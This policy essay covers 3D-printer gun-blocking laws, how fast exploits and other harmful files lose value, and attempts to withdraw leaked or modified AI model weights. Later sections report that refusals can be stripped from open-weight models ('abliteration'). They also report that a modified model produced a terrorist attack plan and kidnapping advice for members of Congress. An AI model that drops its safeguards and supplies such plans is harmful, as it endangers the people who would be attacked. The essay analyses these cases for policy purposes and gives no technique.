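Earlier versions of the California bill were much stricter. According to the summaries in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), the state would at first have certified detection software itself. By June, legislators had changed the bill so that manufacturers would vouch for each printer model and the state would publish a list of those models. The sales ban would have started on 1 December 2029, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Disabling the blocking technology to make guns would also have been a crime. The state would have had to set acceptable rates for missed guns and false alarms, but could not have required perfect detection.

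None of these requirements survived, although the department may still ask manufacturers to certify their own printers. Fabbaloo's *California AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Passes Legislature, Awaits Governor’s Decision* says the final version avoided all the technical problems by starting a waiting period. That is accurate, but waiting for evidence that blocking works seems more sensible than setting a date in the hope that it will.

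People in both states can keep using printers they already own. The June version of the California bill exempted private sales of older printers, but the final law does not. Unless the department adds an exception, the law as written will prohibit people from selling used printers that lack blocking technology after the restriction begins, though they could still legally give them away.

### Altered designs and false alarms

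Opponents say that anyone who wants to get past the software can. The coalition argues that changing a design enough to avoid detection takes very little skill, and that people can reshape or combine innocent-looking pieces after printing them. Stevenson (2026), in *Why US States Are Pursuing 3D Printer Gun-Detection Laws*, accepts that software could detect particular shapes but says there are "countless ways" around it.

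Many hobby printers run open-source firmware, so owners can also replace it with a version that doesn't check for gun parts. People can build a whole printer from common components, too. Open-weight AI models have the same weakness, since users can remove the refusals trained into them.

Software strict enough to catch altered gun parts will also refuse ordinary objects more often. Rory Mir of EFF, the digital-rights group, told the Associated Press that a harmless pipe might look like a gun part, and that an S-shaped wall hanger might resemble a rifle conversion device. Brackets and other machine parts could also be mistaken for gun parts.

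Even if the software were accurate, most of the print jobs it refused would be innocent, because so few jobs are for gun parts. Suppose, using invented figures, that one job in 100,000 is for a gun part, and that the software catches 95% of those jobs but also refuses 1% of the others. Out of 10 million jobs, 100 would be for gun parts, and the software would stop 95 of them. It would also refuse about 100,000 innocent jobs, or about 1,050 for each gun job it caught. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 105,000 for the software to refuse only one innocent job for each gun job it caught.

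At a 1% rate, a hobbyist who prints 200 objects a year would have two refused, which is annoying but bearable. A business that prints 1,000 objects a week would have ten refused and would want a quick way to override the software. But an override that any customer can use will also work for someone making a gun. If the manufacturer's employees review the refusals instead, they will have to check about 100,000 designs to find 95 gun parts.

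The 95% detection rate also applies to only one attempt. Someone whose print job is refused can alter the design and try again. If each new version had an independent 5% chance of getting through, 14 attempts would give slightly better than even odds of at least one success. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because software that detects one version of a part may well detect the next. A printer could report repeated refusals to the manufacturer or the police, but this would require the monitoring that privacy groups object to.

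### Would a weak barrier still help?

Supporters reply that the software does not have to stop experts. Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, argues that rules on files and printers together would add barriers for people who want to make illegal guns, according to *As California Debates AB 2047, New York’s Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns*. Everytown, the gun-control group that sponsored the California bill, told legislators that police had arrested a 14-year-old in Santa Rosa for making a gun with a 3D printer.

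A check that recognised popular gun designs would probably stop a teenager who had downloaded one and knew little about printing. But one skilled person could alter a design to pass the check and post the new file. The teenager would then only have to find that file, much as people who could not have broken DVD encryption themselves could download DeCSS. The state could add the altered design to its library, and updated printers would refuse it, but somebody could then post another. The updates would still make casual gun printing slower and less reliable if most owners installed them.

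It would do much less about people who make guns to sell. Everytown also cites a San Jose teenager whom police found with 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns and two printers. Someone who had done that much work would hardly have given up because he needed a newer file or different firmware.

Blocking should work best where the user does not own the printer. Everytown wants schools, libraries and community workshops to restrict their machines, which they can do without a new law. These owners have good reason to leave the blocking software on, and they can review a refused design and approve it if it is something harmless, such as a bracket.

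Printers sold before the restrictions begin are a larger gap. Bill Decker, who heads the Association of 3D Printing, estimates that there are more than 3 million printers worldwide, up from 30,000 in 2012. Manufacturers will sell printers for several more years before either state's ban begins. Decker says "it's not going to work", although his association supports both states' measures.

People could also buy an unblocked printer in another state. Syracuse Law Review's *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* predicts that manufacturers will add the software to printers sold everywhere because New York and California are such large markets. They may do so if the software is cheap and rarely makes mistakes. If it often refuses ordinary objects, they would do better to switch it on only in printers sold in those two states.

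The laws may also face constitutional challenges. In June, Judiciary committee staff saw little conflict with the right to bear arms, because the bill regulated the sale of machines and not guns. Two months later, Judge O'Connor held in Texas that the right includes making a gun. His ruling does not bind courts in California, but opponents of the law will probably cite it. The staff were less certain about free speech, since a law that makes a company install particular software might compel it to speak.

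### Why banknotes are easier to detect

Many colour copiers refuse to copy banknotes, and some image-editing programs, including Adobe Photoshop, refuse to open pictures of them. This shows that manufacturers can block one use of a general-purpose product with little inconvenience to ordinary users. But banknotes are far easier for software to recognise than gun parts are.

Many banknotes carry a fixed pattern of small rings that copiers can recognise. Central banks deliberately add it, and a group of them also supplies detection software for image editors. The pattern rarely appears on anything else, so there are few false alarms. A forger could try to remove it, but the forged note must still look real, which limits how much he can change.

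Nobody can put a similar mark on gun parts, because the people who design them want printers to make them. A gun part also only has to work, so its designer can change the outside a good deal, while an ordinary tube may have almost the same shape as a barrel. The nearest equivalent to detecting the banknote pattern is checking for an exact match with a known gun file, which causes few false alarms but fails as soon as someone edits the file.

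Unlike owners of hobby printers, copier owners also seldom replace the software. A serious forger can still use other equipment, so the refusal mainly prevents casual copying. Supporters of the printer laws hope for a similar result, but they would have to achieve it without the fixed pattern.

### The lawsuit over printer filament

On 5 October 2026, San Diego County sued Polymaker, a Shanghai company that makes filament, the plastic thread that most home 3D printers melt to form objects. Tom's Hardware's *State of California sues 3D printer filament company Polymaker* (2026) explains that California regulates any article marketed or sold to become the frame or receiver of a gun. The county accepts that filament is legal, but argues that Polymaker's filament falls under this rule because the company sought customers who print guns. Much of the complaint concerns a YouTube presenter popular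 with that group, whom Polymaker sponsored and later hired.

*New California ghost gun lawsuit takes aim at company* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that San Diego police found spools of the filament and printed guns in a 16-year-old's home workshop. Polymaker did not respond to the newspaper.

A win for the county could cost Polymaker money and make other companies more careful about whom they sponsor. It would do little to keep filament from people who print guns, because the same plastic is used for toys and brackets and a spool costs $20 to $30. Tom's Hardware warns that the case could expose every supplier of raw materials to similar claims. That seems exaggerated if the court bases its decision on Polymaker's marketing, since most suppliers do not advertise to gun makers.

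## How fast exploits, decryption tools and gun designs lose harmful value

New York and California may not require 3D printers that block gun printing until 2029 or later. By then people will own different printers and share different gun designs, so the danger may be larger or smaller than the one legislators had in mind. The harmful value of the files already online, meaning how much harm they still let people do, can rise or fall even though the files stay the same.

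A simple model multiplies three quantities:

H(t) = U(t) × E(t) × D(t)

H is the harmful value at time t. U is the number of people able and willing to use the file, E is the share of possible targets still open to it, and D is the average harm from a successful use. In this model, each user makes one attempt on a random target.

Suppose 1,000 people can use an exploit, each person tries it once, 20% of computers are vulnerable, and each success does one unit of harm. The harmful value is 200. A year later, patches have cut the vulnerable share to 5%, but someone has published an easier version and there are now 3,000 users. The harmful value is 150. Patches have removed three-quarters of the targets, but the harmful value has fallen by only a quarter. With 5,000 users, it would have risen to 250.

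The model fits worms less well, because one person who releases a worm may reach almost every vulnerable machine, leaving little for a second attacker to add. The number of users matters much more for guns, since each builder has to make a weapon and then use it.

### Half-lives after a patch

If owners patch a constant share of the remaining machines each day, the number still open falls exponentially:

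N(t) = N0 × 2^(−t/h)

N0 is the number of vulnerable machines when the patch comes out, and h is the half-life, the time that number takes to halve. WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft's patch. With an illustrative half-life of 30 days, 2^(−59/30), or about 26%, of the machines would still have been vulnerable. If owners never patch 5% of machines, the share rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.256, or about 29%.

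| Days after the patch | Still open if everyone eventually patches | Still open if 5% never do |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 72% | 74% |
| 30 | 50% | 53% |
| 59 (WannaCry) | 26% | 29% |
| 105 (NotPetya) | 9% | 13% |
| 365 | 0.02% | 5% |

Machines that nobody ever patches hardly affect the early figures, but after a year they make up nearly all the machines that are still vulnerable. Out of a million machines, about 220 would still be vulnerable by then if every machine were eventually patched, compared with about 50,200 if some never were.

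Real patching follows this pattern only roughly. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports results from more than a billion records that Qualys, which sells software for finding unpatched machines, contributed to Verizon's yearly report on data breaches. It measures time from when CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, adds a flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. In 2025, 35% of cases were still open 28 days later, up from 27% in 2024. About 9% had no prospect of closing soon.

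A half-life of 15 or 16 days, with 9% never patched, would match the 2025 figure for day 28 and leave about 76% unpatched after one week. CISO Platform, a site for security managers, reports a measured share of 60% to 70% after one week. Organisations therefore seem to patch quickly in the first week and more slowly afterwards, presumably because they start with the machines that are easiest to patch.

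A typical small firm in 2017 probably patched more slowly than Qualys's customers, who pay someone to look for unpatched machines. CISA's listing may also come well after the patch, which would make the measured half-life look shorter than it is.

The number of open targets rose even though the percentage fell. Qualys counts each flaw on each machine separately, and its total grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million over four years. The number still open at day 28 grew from 31 million (45%) to 184 million (35%). Abbasi concludes that patching by hand is close to its limit and that companies should automate it. Qualys would profit from that advice, but the figures support it.

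Verizon's own figures look worse. CyberScoop reports that the median time to patch one of these flaws fully rose from 32 days to 43 in 2025. The more than 13,000 organisations in the study had fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws, down from 38%. Qualys gives a median of nine days from finding a flaw to closing it. The figures probably differ because Qualys counts single machines, whereas an organisation has fully fixed a flaw only when it has patched every machine. One unpatched machine can put the others at risk, as NotPetya could spread from it to patched machines on the same network.

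### How long a secret flaw lasts

A software company cannot patch a flaw it does not know about. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the research institute RAND, estimated how long such flaws stay secret. A group of exploit developers, given the pseudonym BUSBY, provided records of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. In the study, an exploit "died" when its flaw became publicly known.

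Many of the flaws were still secret when the study ended, so averaging only the completed lifetimes would have given too low a figure. Ablon and Bogart instead used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They applied it to the 127 exploits with a known starting date and a clear status. The median lifetime was 5.07 years. A quarter of the exploits lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. The mean was 6.9 years, with a margin of error from 5.4 to 8.8.

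A secret flaw therefore has a half-life of about five years, which is 60 to 120 times the half-life of 15 to 30 days for unpatched machines. The comparison is loose because one figure describes flaws and the other describes machines, but every machine running the affected software stays vulnerable while the flaw is secret. The NSA used EternalBlue for more than five years, close to the median for secret flaws.

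Ablon and Bogart also estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of a stockpile of flaws in a year, and less than 1% in 90 days. At a steady 5.7% a year, the chance that a given flaw is disclosed within five years is about 25%, but the median lifetime implies 50%. The two figures come from different methods, and the true figure for any agency could be below 25% or above 50%. Neither includes theft, which is how EternalBlue leaked.

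Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that the dataset is small and may be unusual. It adds that critics of secrecy worry most about rival governments finding the same flaw and keeping quiet, which the study could not observe. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reports that an exploit seller put the average life nearer to one year, though he may handle a different kind of exploit. BUSBY had bought nine of its exploits from outsiders, and those of the nine that died had lasted less than a year and a half on average.

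A separate study by RAND found average life spans of about three years for flaws in IT infrastructure software. It used publicly catalogued flaws, and leaving out those still secret probably shortens the average. Even the exploit seller's figure of one year is many times longer than the half-life of unpatched machines in the Qualys data.

### A patch also tells attackers where to look

When a company releases a patch, attackers can find the flaw by comparing the new version of the software with the old one. Ablon and Bogart think it is understandable that companies say little about what their patches fix.

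BUSBY's developers took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, and almost a third of their exploits took a week or less. If the number of unpatched machines halved every 30 days, an attacker who began work on the day of a patch and needed 22 days would finish with 60% of machines still vulnerable, compared with 98% if he needed one day.

Owners who never install a patch are worse off once it comes out, because many more people can then find the flaw. This gives a company reason to prepare a patch carefully before releasing it, and the low rediscovery rate over 90 days suggests that it usually has time to do so. It was a poor reason to delay the EternalBlue patch, because thieves already had the finished exploit.

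Google estimates that the average time from a patch to the first exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024 and minus seven days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Writing for Google's security firm Mandiant in *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) takes the negative average to mean that attackers routinely exploit flaws that have no patch yet.

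Such an average can mislead, because a few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can pull it far down. Patching is still useful when the average is negative. In 2025, at least two groups attacked a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before the patch was released, and three more attacked it afterwards. Owners who patched at once were too late to stop the earlier groups but could still keep out the other three.

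The time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on CISA's list is also shrinking. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) gives a median of 5.0 days in 2025, down from 8.5, and a mean of 28.5 days, down from 61.0. Attacks presumably begin somewhat earlier, since CISA lists a flaw only once it has evidence of attacks. Rapid7 also counted 146 new serious flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, about twice as many as in 2024, but attackers exploited only 0.8% of all disclosed flaws.

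Verizon blames AI for some of the acceleration and claims that attackers' use of it is shrinking the time for defence "from months to mere hours" (quoted in IT Brew's *By the numbers*). Kutscher, more cautiously, writes that most successful intrusions in 2025 still resulted from ordinary human and organisational failures. Both may be right, since AI could speed up exploit writing without being the reason a company left its server unpatched.

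Some owners have little time to secure their servers. GitLab, which makes software for storing and developing code, patched a severe flaw in October 2026. According to a BleepingComputer report on Shadowserver's *Media Coverage* page, CISA confirmed attacks on 30 October and ordered federal agencies to secure their servers by that Sunday. It could not give such an order to anyone else. More than 1,000 servers on the internet were still open to attack three weeks after the patch.

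Attackers usually lose interest in a flaw as it ages. According to jcmunera (2026), a blog post on the Verizon report, the chance of renewed exploitation halves after about 30 days, again by 90 days, and again by about nine months. Each halving takes longer than the one before, so the decline has no single half-life. After a year, the chance is about the same as for a flaw that nobody ever exploited.

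### EternalBlue after WannaCry

EternalBlue stayed in use for much longer than that. Several groups counted its remaining targets in 2017 and, as in the DoublePulsar scans, found far more reachable machines than vulnerable ones.

Four days after WannaCry appeared, Rapid7 (2017) found over a million devices with file sharing open to the internet, more than 800,000 of them running Windows. It did not test them for the flaw, but cited other researchers' estimates that up to 30% were vulnerable. A month after the attack, Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, counted 2.3 million exposed file-sharing services in *Analyzing Post-WannaCry SMB Exposure*. Some 96% of the services still supported SMBv1, but only 91,081, or 4%, were vulnerable to EternalBlue, so counting every SMBv1 service as vulnerable would have overstated the number of vulnerable ones about 24-fold.

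In July, Threatpost reported results from a free scanner that the researcher Elad Erez had built so companies could check their own networks. The scanner found a larger vulnerable share, perhaps because it could reach machines inside private networks and because worried owners were more likely to use it.

| Date in 2017 | Source | File sharing reachable | SMBv1 in use | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
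| May | Rapid7 | Over 1 million | Not counted | Not tested |
| June | Shodan | 2,306,820 | 96% | 91,081 (4%) |
| July | Threatpost | 537,000 | 258,000 | 60,000 (11%) |

The two scans covered different machines, so the drop from 91,081 to 60,000 does not measure a month of patching. Shodan did track one decline with its own scans, from about 100,000 services with the DoublePulsar backdoor at first to 16,206 by June.

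Kulkarni and colleagues, who work for an antivirus company, saw detections of EternalBlue rise steeply into 2018, even as owners patched their machines. Ready-made versions had spread online, and other criminals could adapt them without understanding the flaw. A detection is a blocked or observed attempt, and one infected machine can make thousands, so detections could rise while the number of vulnerable machines fell. The rise does suggest that more people were using the exploit.

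Packet Storm's *Why the 'fixed' Windows EternalBlue exploit won't die* reports that in 2018 the antivirus firm Avira found about 300,000 affected computers. Many ran pirated copies of Windows without the patch, so they were reinfected whenever Avira's software removed an infection. Avira's total is more than three times Shodan's, but this does not mean that exposure had grown, because antivirus software runs on the computer itself and can detect infections that an internet scan would miss.

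Harm per infection probably fell. NotPetya had cost some companies hundreds of millions of dollars. Many attackers now used EternalBlue to mine cryptocurrency, which slows a computer and wastes electricity but usually leaves the owner's files intact. One such network, Smominru, controlled 526,000 machines at its peak and earned its operators an estimated $3.6 million, or about $7 a machine.

The remaining targets are mostly old. Panda Security's *EternalBlue Exploit* gives medical equipment, like the NHS scanners, as a common example and says that Windows 11 does not have the flaw. Old systems can stay online long after support ends. In March 2026, Shadowserver's *Over 511 000 End-of-Life Microsoft IIS instances seen in our daily scans* reported many web servers running versions that Microsoft no longer ordinarily supports. More than 227,000 of them were too old even for its extended security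 updates. Many may have the 2017 patch, so these figures do not measure how many systems EternalBlue could still attack, but they show how much obsolete software remains on the open internet.

### DVDs and the move to streaming

The studios could not patch the DVDs they had already sold, and as they issued more, DeCSS and later programs could decrypt a growing number of films. But the value of a copied DVD fell. An American DVD has 480 lines of picture and a Blu-ray disc has up to 1,080, so fewer people wanted a copy made from a DVD once sharper copies were circulating. Blu-ray also had stronger encryption that its licensing body could partly renew. Netflix began streaming in 2007, and as customers moved to such services, the studios had fewer disc sales to lose to copying. Many new laptops have no disc drive, so their owners cannot use DeCSS without buying one.

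All this took more than a decade, and the studios did most of it to sell films, not to defeat DeCSS. It did not end film copying, because people copy streamed films with other tools. But a streaming company can change its encryption and update its app, which the studios could not do with DVDs, so a tool that works today may fail next month.

### Guns and better designs

Printed guns have become more dangerous since 2013, mainly because more people can make them. Bill Decker estimates that the number of 3D printers has grown a hundredfold. If one printer owner in 100,000 tried to print a gun each year, that growth alone would have raised the number of attempts from about one every three years to 30 a year. Better instructions and easier designs may also have raised the share of owners who succeed.

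More people can print the Liberator file than in 2013, but it has not necessarily become more harmful, because anyone who wants a working weapon now has better designs to choose from. The FGC-9, for example, can fire repeatedly, so the harm per use of printed guns has probably risen too.

A human body can't be patched against bullets the way a computer can be patched against an exploit. Armour, guards and metal detectors protect only particular people and places, and they cost money every day, whereas a patched computer stays patched. Changes in ammunition are also unlikely to make the gun designs obsolete soon. The common 9-millimetre cartridge dates from the early 1900s and should still be available in 20 years for guns built today.

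### Whether anyone can change the target

| | Capable users | Open targets | Harm per use | Who can change the target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EternalBlue | Rose as ready-made versions spread | Mostly closed within months | Probably fell with the move to mining | Microsoft, if owners install the patch |
| DeCSS | Fell as disc drives disappeared | Rose while the studios issued more DVDs | Fell as better copies appeared | Nobody, for discs already sold |
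| Printed guns | Rose with cheaper printers and easier designs | Stayed the same | Probably rose with repeating designs | Nobody |

The patching formula can describe all three cases if r is the share of targets that nobody will ever change. The share still vulnerable at time t is then r + (1 − r) × 2^(−t/h), where h is the time it takes to fix half of the targets that will eventually be fixed. For Windows machines after a patch, r may be 5% to 10% and h may be a few weeks. For DVDs already sold and for human bodies, r is 100%, so the vulnerable share never falls. The danger can then decline only if fewer people can use the file or each use does less harm.

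Where someone can change the target, the speed of the change usually matters more than its completeness. A patch with a 30-day half-life that never reaches 5% of machines would leave an average of about 6% open to attack over ten years, while steadily replacing every machine over the same period would leave an average of 50% open. Because the patch leaves its 5% open for good, its total exposure, counted in machine-years, would eventually catch up, but only after nearly a century. This reasoning fails inside a single network, where a worm may need only one open machine.

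## Attempts to withdraw AI model weights

Since 2022, developers and hosting sites have tried several times to withdraw or restrict AI models that people had already downloaded. These attempts are the only direct evidence of what happens when someone tries to recall model weights, although most of the models could do little harm compared with EternalBlue. The reasons for withdrawing them ranged from racist output to copyright.

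### GPT-4chan

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine-learning researcher, trained an existing open-weight model on more than 130 million posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for racist abuse. Bots running his model, GPT-4chan, wrote over 30,000 posts on the same board. He also put the weights on Hugging Face, which had no content policy for such a case at the time, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023).

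Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, announced his first decision in *Decision to Post*, a discussion opened by KCramer. He called the bot experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but kept the weights online because researchers could learn from them. He required warnings and switched off the tool that let visitors try the model in a browser. One commenter pointed out that this did not address the main danger, since anyone with the weights could generate far more posts automatically. Hugging Face then hurriedly added a gate, which makes people accept conditions before downloading a model, and soon blocked downloads altogether.

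Hugging Face later made the block indefinite. A member of its staff explained in *Conditions for availability* that they had found no licence or gate that would ensure people used the model only for research. The company needed no court order or legal claim against Kilcher, because it was only refusing to host a file on its own site.

By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,000 times, and one user had already put the weights on the Internet Archive. Kilcher's page on Hugging Face listed checksums, short codes computed from a file, which let people confirm that a copy from elsewhere matched the original. Kilcher asked whether he could link to another source, and the staff member thought not, because that would defeat the purpose of the block.

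Kilcher challenged his critics to name a harm that GPT-4chan made possible but that older free models, or a list of swear words, did not. Another commenter's best answer was that this model was exceptionally prone to produce abuse. That did make abuse easier to generate, but the block probably prevented little harm, because the forum posts were a published dataset and somebody else could have trained a similar model.

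Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face a few weeks before the release, giving the company its only chance to act before other people had copies of the model. The staff member regretted not asking him to delay the release.

### LLaMA and miqu

On 24 February 2023, Meta began offering the weights of its language model LLaMA, but only to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later, someone on 4chan posted a link to the whole package on BitTorrent, where users download files from one another instead of from a central site. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that users soon put the model on GitHub and Hugging Face, and that Meta filed takedown requests.

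Limiting access to approved people, as Meta did, fails if one of them leaks the file. Suppose Meta approved 1,000 people and each had a 1 in 500 chance of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.998^1,000, or about 86%. To keep the overall chance below 10%, each person's chance would have to be under about 1 in 9,500.

Meta's takedown requests relied on copyright. In a notice dated 20 March 2023, a contractor acting for Meta named one GitHub repository (a project folder) and stated that most of other users' copies of it infringed to the same extent (Meta, 2023). GitHub applied the notice to the repository and all its copies, 403 repositories in total. Some may have held only code for downloading the weights, so 403 is not a count of copies of the model.

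GitHub had good reason to comply. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the law the studios used against DeCSS, a host that promptly removes material after a takedown notice generally avoids liability for its users' infringement, without having to decide whether the claim is sound. Meta's claim was uncertain, because US copyright requires a human author and training produces the weights automatically. Meta's licence was also little help against strangers who had downloaded the weights from BitTorrent and never agreed to the licence terms.

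BitTorrent has no central host that could receive a takedown notice. In June 2023, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal complained that the full LLaMA model was "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse*, 2023). A month later, Meta released a better model, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download, which left it little reason to pursue copies of the first.

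The French company Mistral did not try to remove its leaked model. Around 28 January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. He said the file was an old model that had been watermarked and quantised (its numbers were stored less precisely to save space).

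Mistral presumably had a contract with the customer that forbade the upload. But in public, Mensch only proposed an edit to the model's page, suggesting that the uploader "Might consider attribution". Hugging Face left the files up. Users converted them back to a larger format that is easier to train further, though this could not restore the lost precision. A watermark may help a company trace a leak, but it doesn't stop anyone from running the model.

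Commenters praised Mistral for its good humour, and the company said it already had something better. Its response is evidence that the old model was worth little to it, but does not show whether a determined takedown would have worked.

### WizardLM 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released the weights of a language model, WizardLM 2, then deleted them a few hours later because they had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output. The model might have passed that test. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, so the deletion came too late to recall it.

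There were two attempts to withdraw the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. Runway, a New York company that had helped develop Stable Diffusion, published this version on Hugging Face in October 2022. Stability AI, another of the developers, asked the site to take it down as leaked intellectual property. Hugging Face flagged the page and waited for a formal legal request, julien-c explained on the company's behalf in *Legal issue(s)*. Runway's chief executive replied that there had been no breach and thanked Stability AI for donating the computing power. Stability AI then withdrew its request.

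The second attempt followed a December 2023 report by the Stanford Internet Observatory that LAION-5B, an index of online images used to train Stable Diffusion, contained links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. 404 Media reported 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside experts had confirmed 1,008. LAION, the non-profit behind the index, took it offline and published a cleaned version eight months later. Cleaning the index did not change models already trained on it, so David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, called for the withdrawal of "tainted models" that could still produce such images.

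Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in late August 2024. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that the removal came days after David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, asked Runway why the model was still available. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of models and code that nobody was maintaining. The timing suggests that the criticism influenced the decision, but Runway did not say so.

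Anyone who had the model could lawfully share it under its licence, which granted "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, no-charge, royalty-free, irrevocable" rights to copy and distribute it, subject to some conditions on use. Nearly two years later, Hugging Face itself still hosted mirrors. *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, by flishh, labels one as a mirror of Runway's "now deprecated" page, and *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, by ZXC172, calls another an "archival re-upload". Software that fetched the model from Runway's page would have stopped working, but its owner could fix it just by entering a new address.

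| Model | Basis for withdrawal | What the host did | Where copies remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan | The host's own decision | Blocked downloads | Internet Archive |
| LLaMA | Copyright | GitHub acted on 403 repositories | BitTorrent |
| miqu | None claimed | Left the files up | Hugging Face |
| WizardLM 2 | The publisher's own decision | Carried re-uploads | GitHub and Hugging Face |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | The publisher's own decision | Carried mirrors | Hugging Face |

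Copyright gave Meta some control over where people could find LLaMA. The other developers either had no copyright claim or did not use it, and copies of their models stayed on ordinary hosting sites, where they were easier to find.

### What hosting sites do about modified models

Gorwa and Veale argue that models are harder for a site to moderate than posts or videos, because a model can reproduce material from its training data and is also a tool with many uses. They found in 2023 that neither the main laws on online platforms nor those on AI clearly covered sites that host models. The sites therefore mostly wrote their own rules.

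When one site bans files, users may move them to another. The image-generation model site Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models designed to recreate real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found in July 2025 that users had uploaded some of these to Hugging Face, using software that could transfer them in batches. Even if all 5,000 models on Hugging Face came from Civitai, they would be at most a tenth of what Civitai deleted. The deletions may therefore have made many of these models harder to find, although nobody has counted the copies on other sites or private computers.

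Hugging Face's content policy forbids sexual content "created without explicit consent". After press investigations in 2025, the company removed some tools for making fake nude images of celebrities. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found that many others remained, including more than a dozen from one user that targeted political figures. Most of the users identified in the earlier investigation still seemed to have accounts. The company apparently removed files that reporters pointed out but did not search thoroughly for similar ones. No American or British law then in force explicitly banned distributing such tools, though Britain had passed a ban that had not yet taken effect.

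Text models with their trained refusals removed are also common. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Abliteration removes refusals by altering the weights. Some people use these models to test their own security or to study how criminals might use AI.

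Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan because it could not be sure that people would use it only for research. The same reasoning would apply to most of these modified models, but the company has left thousands of them up. Removing them would be a much larger job and would achieve less, since free software can now make a new one from the original model within minutes. To keep people from getting a modified version, the site would also have to withdraw the original, which many businesses use. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote one such program, told NPR that he was working to keep it available in case hosting sites take such models down.

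In November 2026, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but still hosted many others that could help with attacks. He questioned whether the company was following its own content policy.

People who can't run a large model themselves can rent access to a modified one. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that offers a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, through a website. The company had not yet introduced robust identity checks. A court could order it to stop, but its customers could still download a similar model and run it elsewhere.

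### Congress and the order to remove DeepSeek

In late April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives tried modified AI models at a closed briefing in Washington. A federally supported terrorism research centre organised the briefing with the House homeland security committee. Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială poate fi manipulată pentru a planifica atacuri teroriste*, citing a Politico report, says researchers asked two models to plan an attack on celebrations of the country's 250th anniversary. The ordinary model refused, and the modified one produced a detailed plan. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, asked a model how someone might kidnap a member of Congress and received an answer in under three seconds.

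The demonstration showed that the models would answer, but not that their answers were accurate or better than search results. Someone planning a kidnapping may gain little from a generic list of places and times. A proper test would compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet.

Garbarino's House Committee on Homeland Security is also investigating American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The committee says that it and the House committee on China wrote to Airbnb and the software company Anysphere in April, and to the delivery company DoorDash in July. The chairmen are mainly concerned with where the models came from, whether their developers copied American models, and what sensitive data the models can access. They acknowledged that the models are cheap and capable, and asked whether the United States offers companies good enough alternatives.

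*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Congress, in the annual defence bill of December 2025, ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose model weights anyone may download. The Pentagon can carry out such an order because it controls its own computers and can discipline staff who keep a copy. It may still have difficulty finding every copy, since a supplier may have built a modified DeepSeek model into a product with a different name.

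The order protects the Pentagon from a model it distrusts, such as one that might write insecure code. It does not protect anyone from people who use DeepSeek's models to do harm, because their copies are on other computers. Deleting a file that an attacker also has helps only if the file endangers its own user, as an unpatched copy of Windows does.

Sharma compares this with the removal of Chinese equipment from rural American telephone networks, which was still unfinished after six years. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion, but the approved costs grew to $4.98 billion. Deleting weights is much cheaper than replacing a radio mast, but an office that has built its software around a model will need time to switch. She adds that Congress has restricted only the government's own purchases of these models, and that a general ban on downloads might be unlawful. CBS News reports that in July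 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights.

### No withdrawal yet over biological or cyber capability

By mid-November 2026, no one was publicly known to have withdrawn an open-weight model because tests had shown that it gave people dangerous biological or cyber capability. The model that Hugging Face removed that month comes closest, but its seller's claim that it was good for cyberattacks is not evidence that it was. The US government had Anthropic switch off Fable 5 in June over its cyber capability, but Fable 5 was a hosted model rather than an open-weight one.

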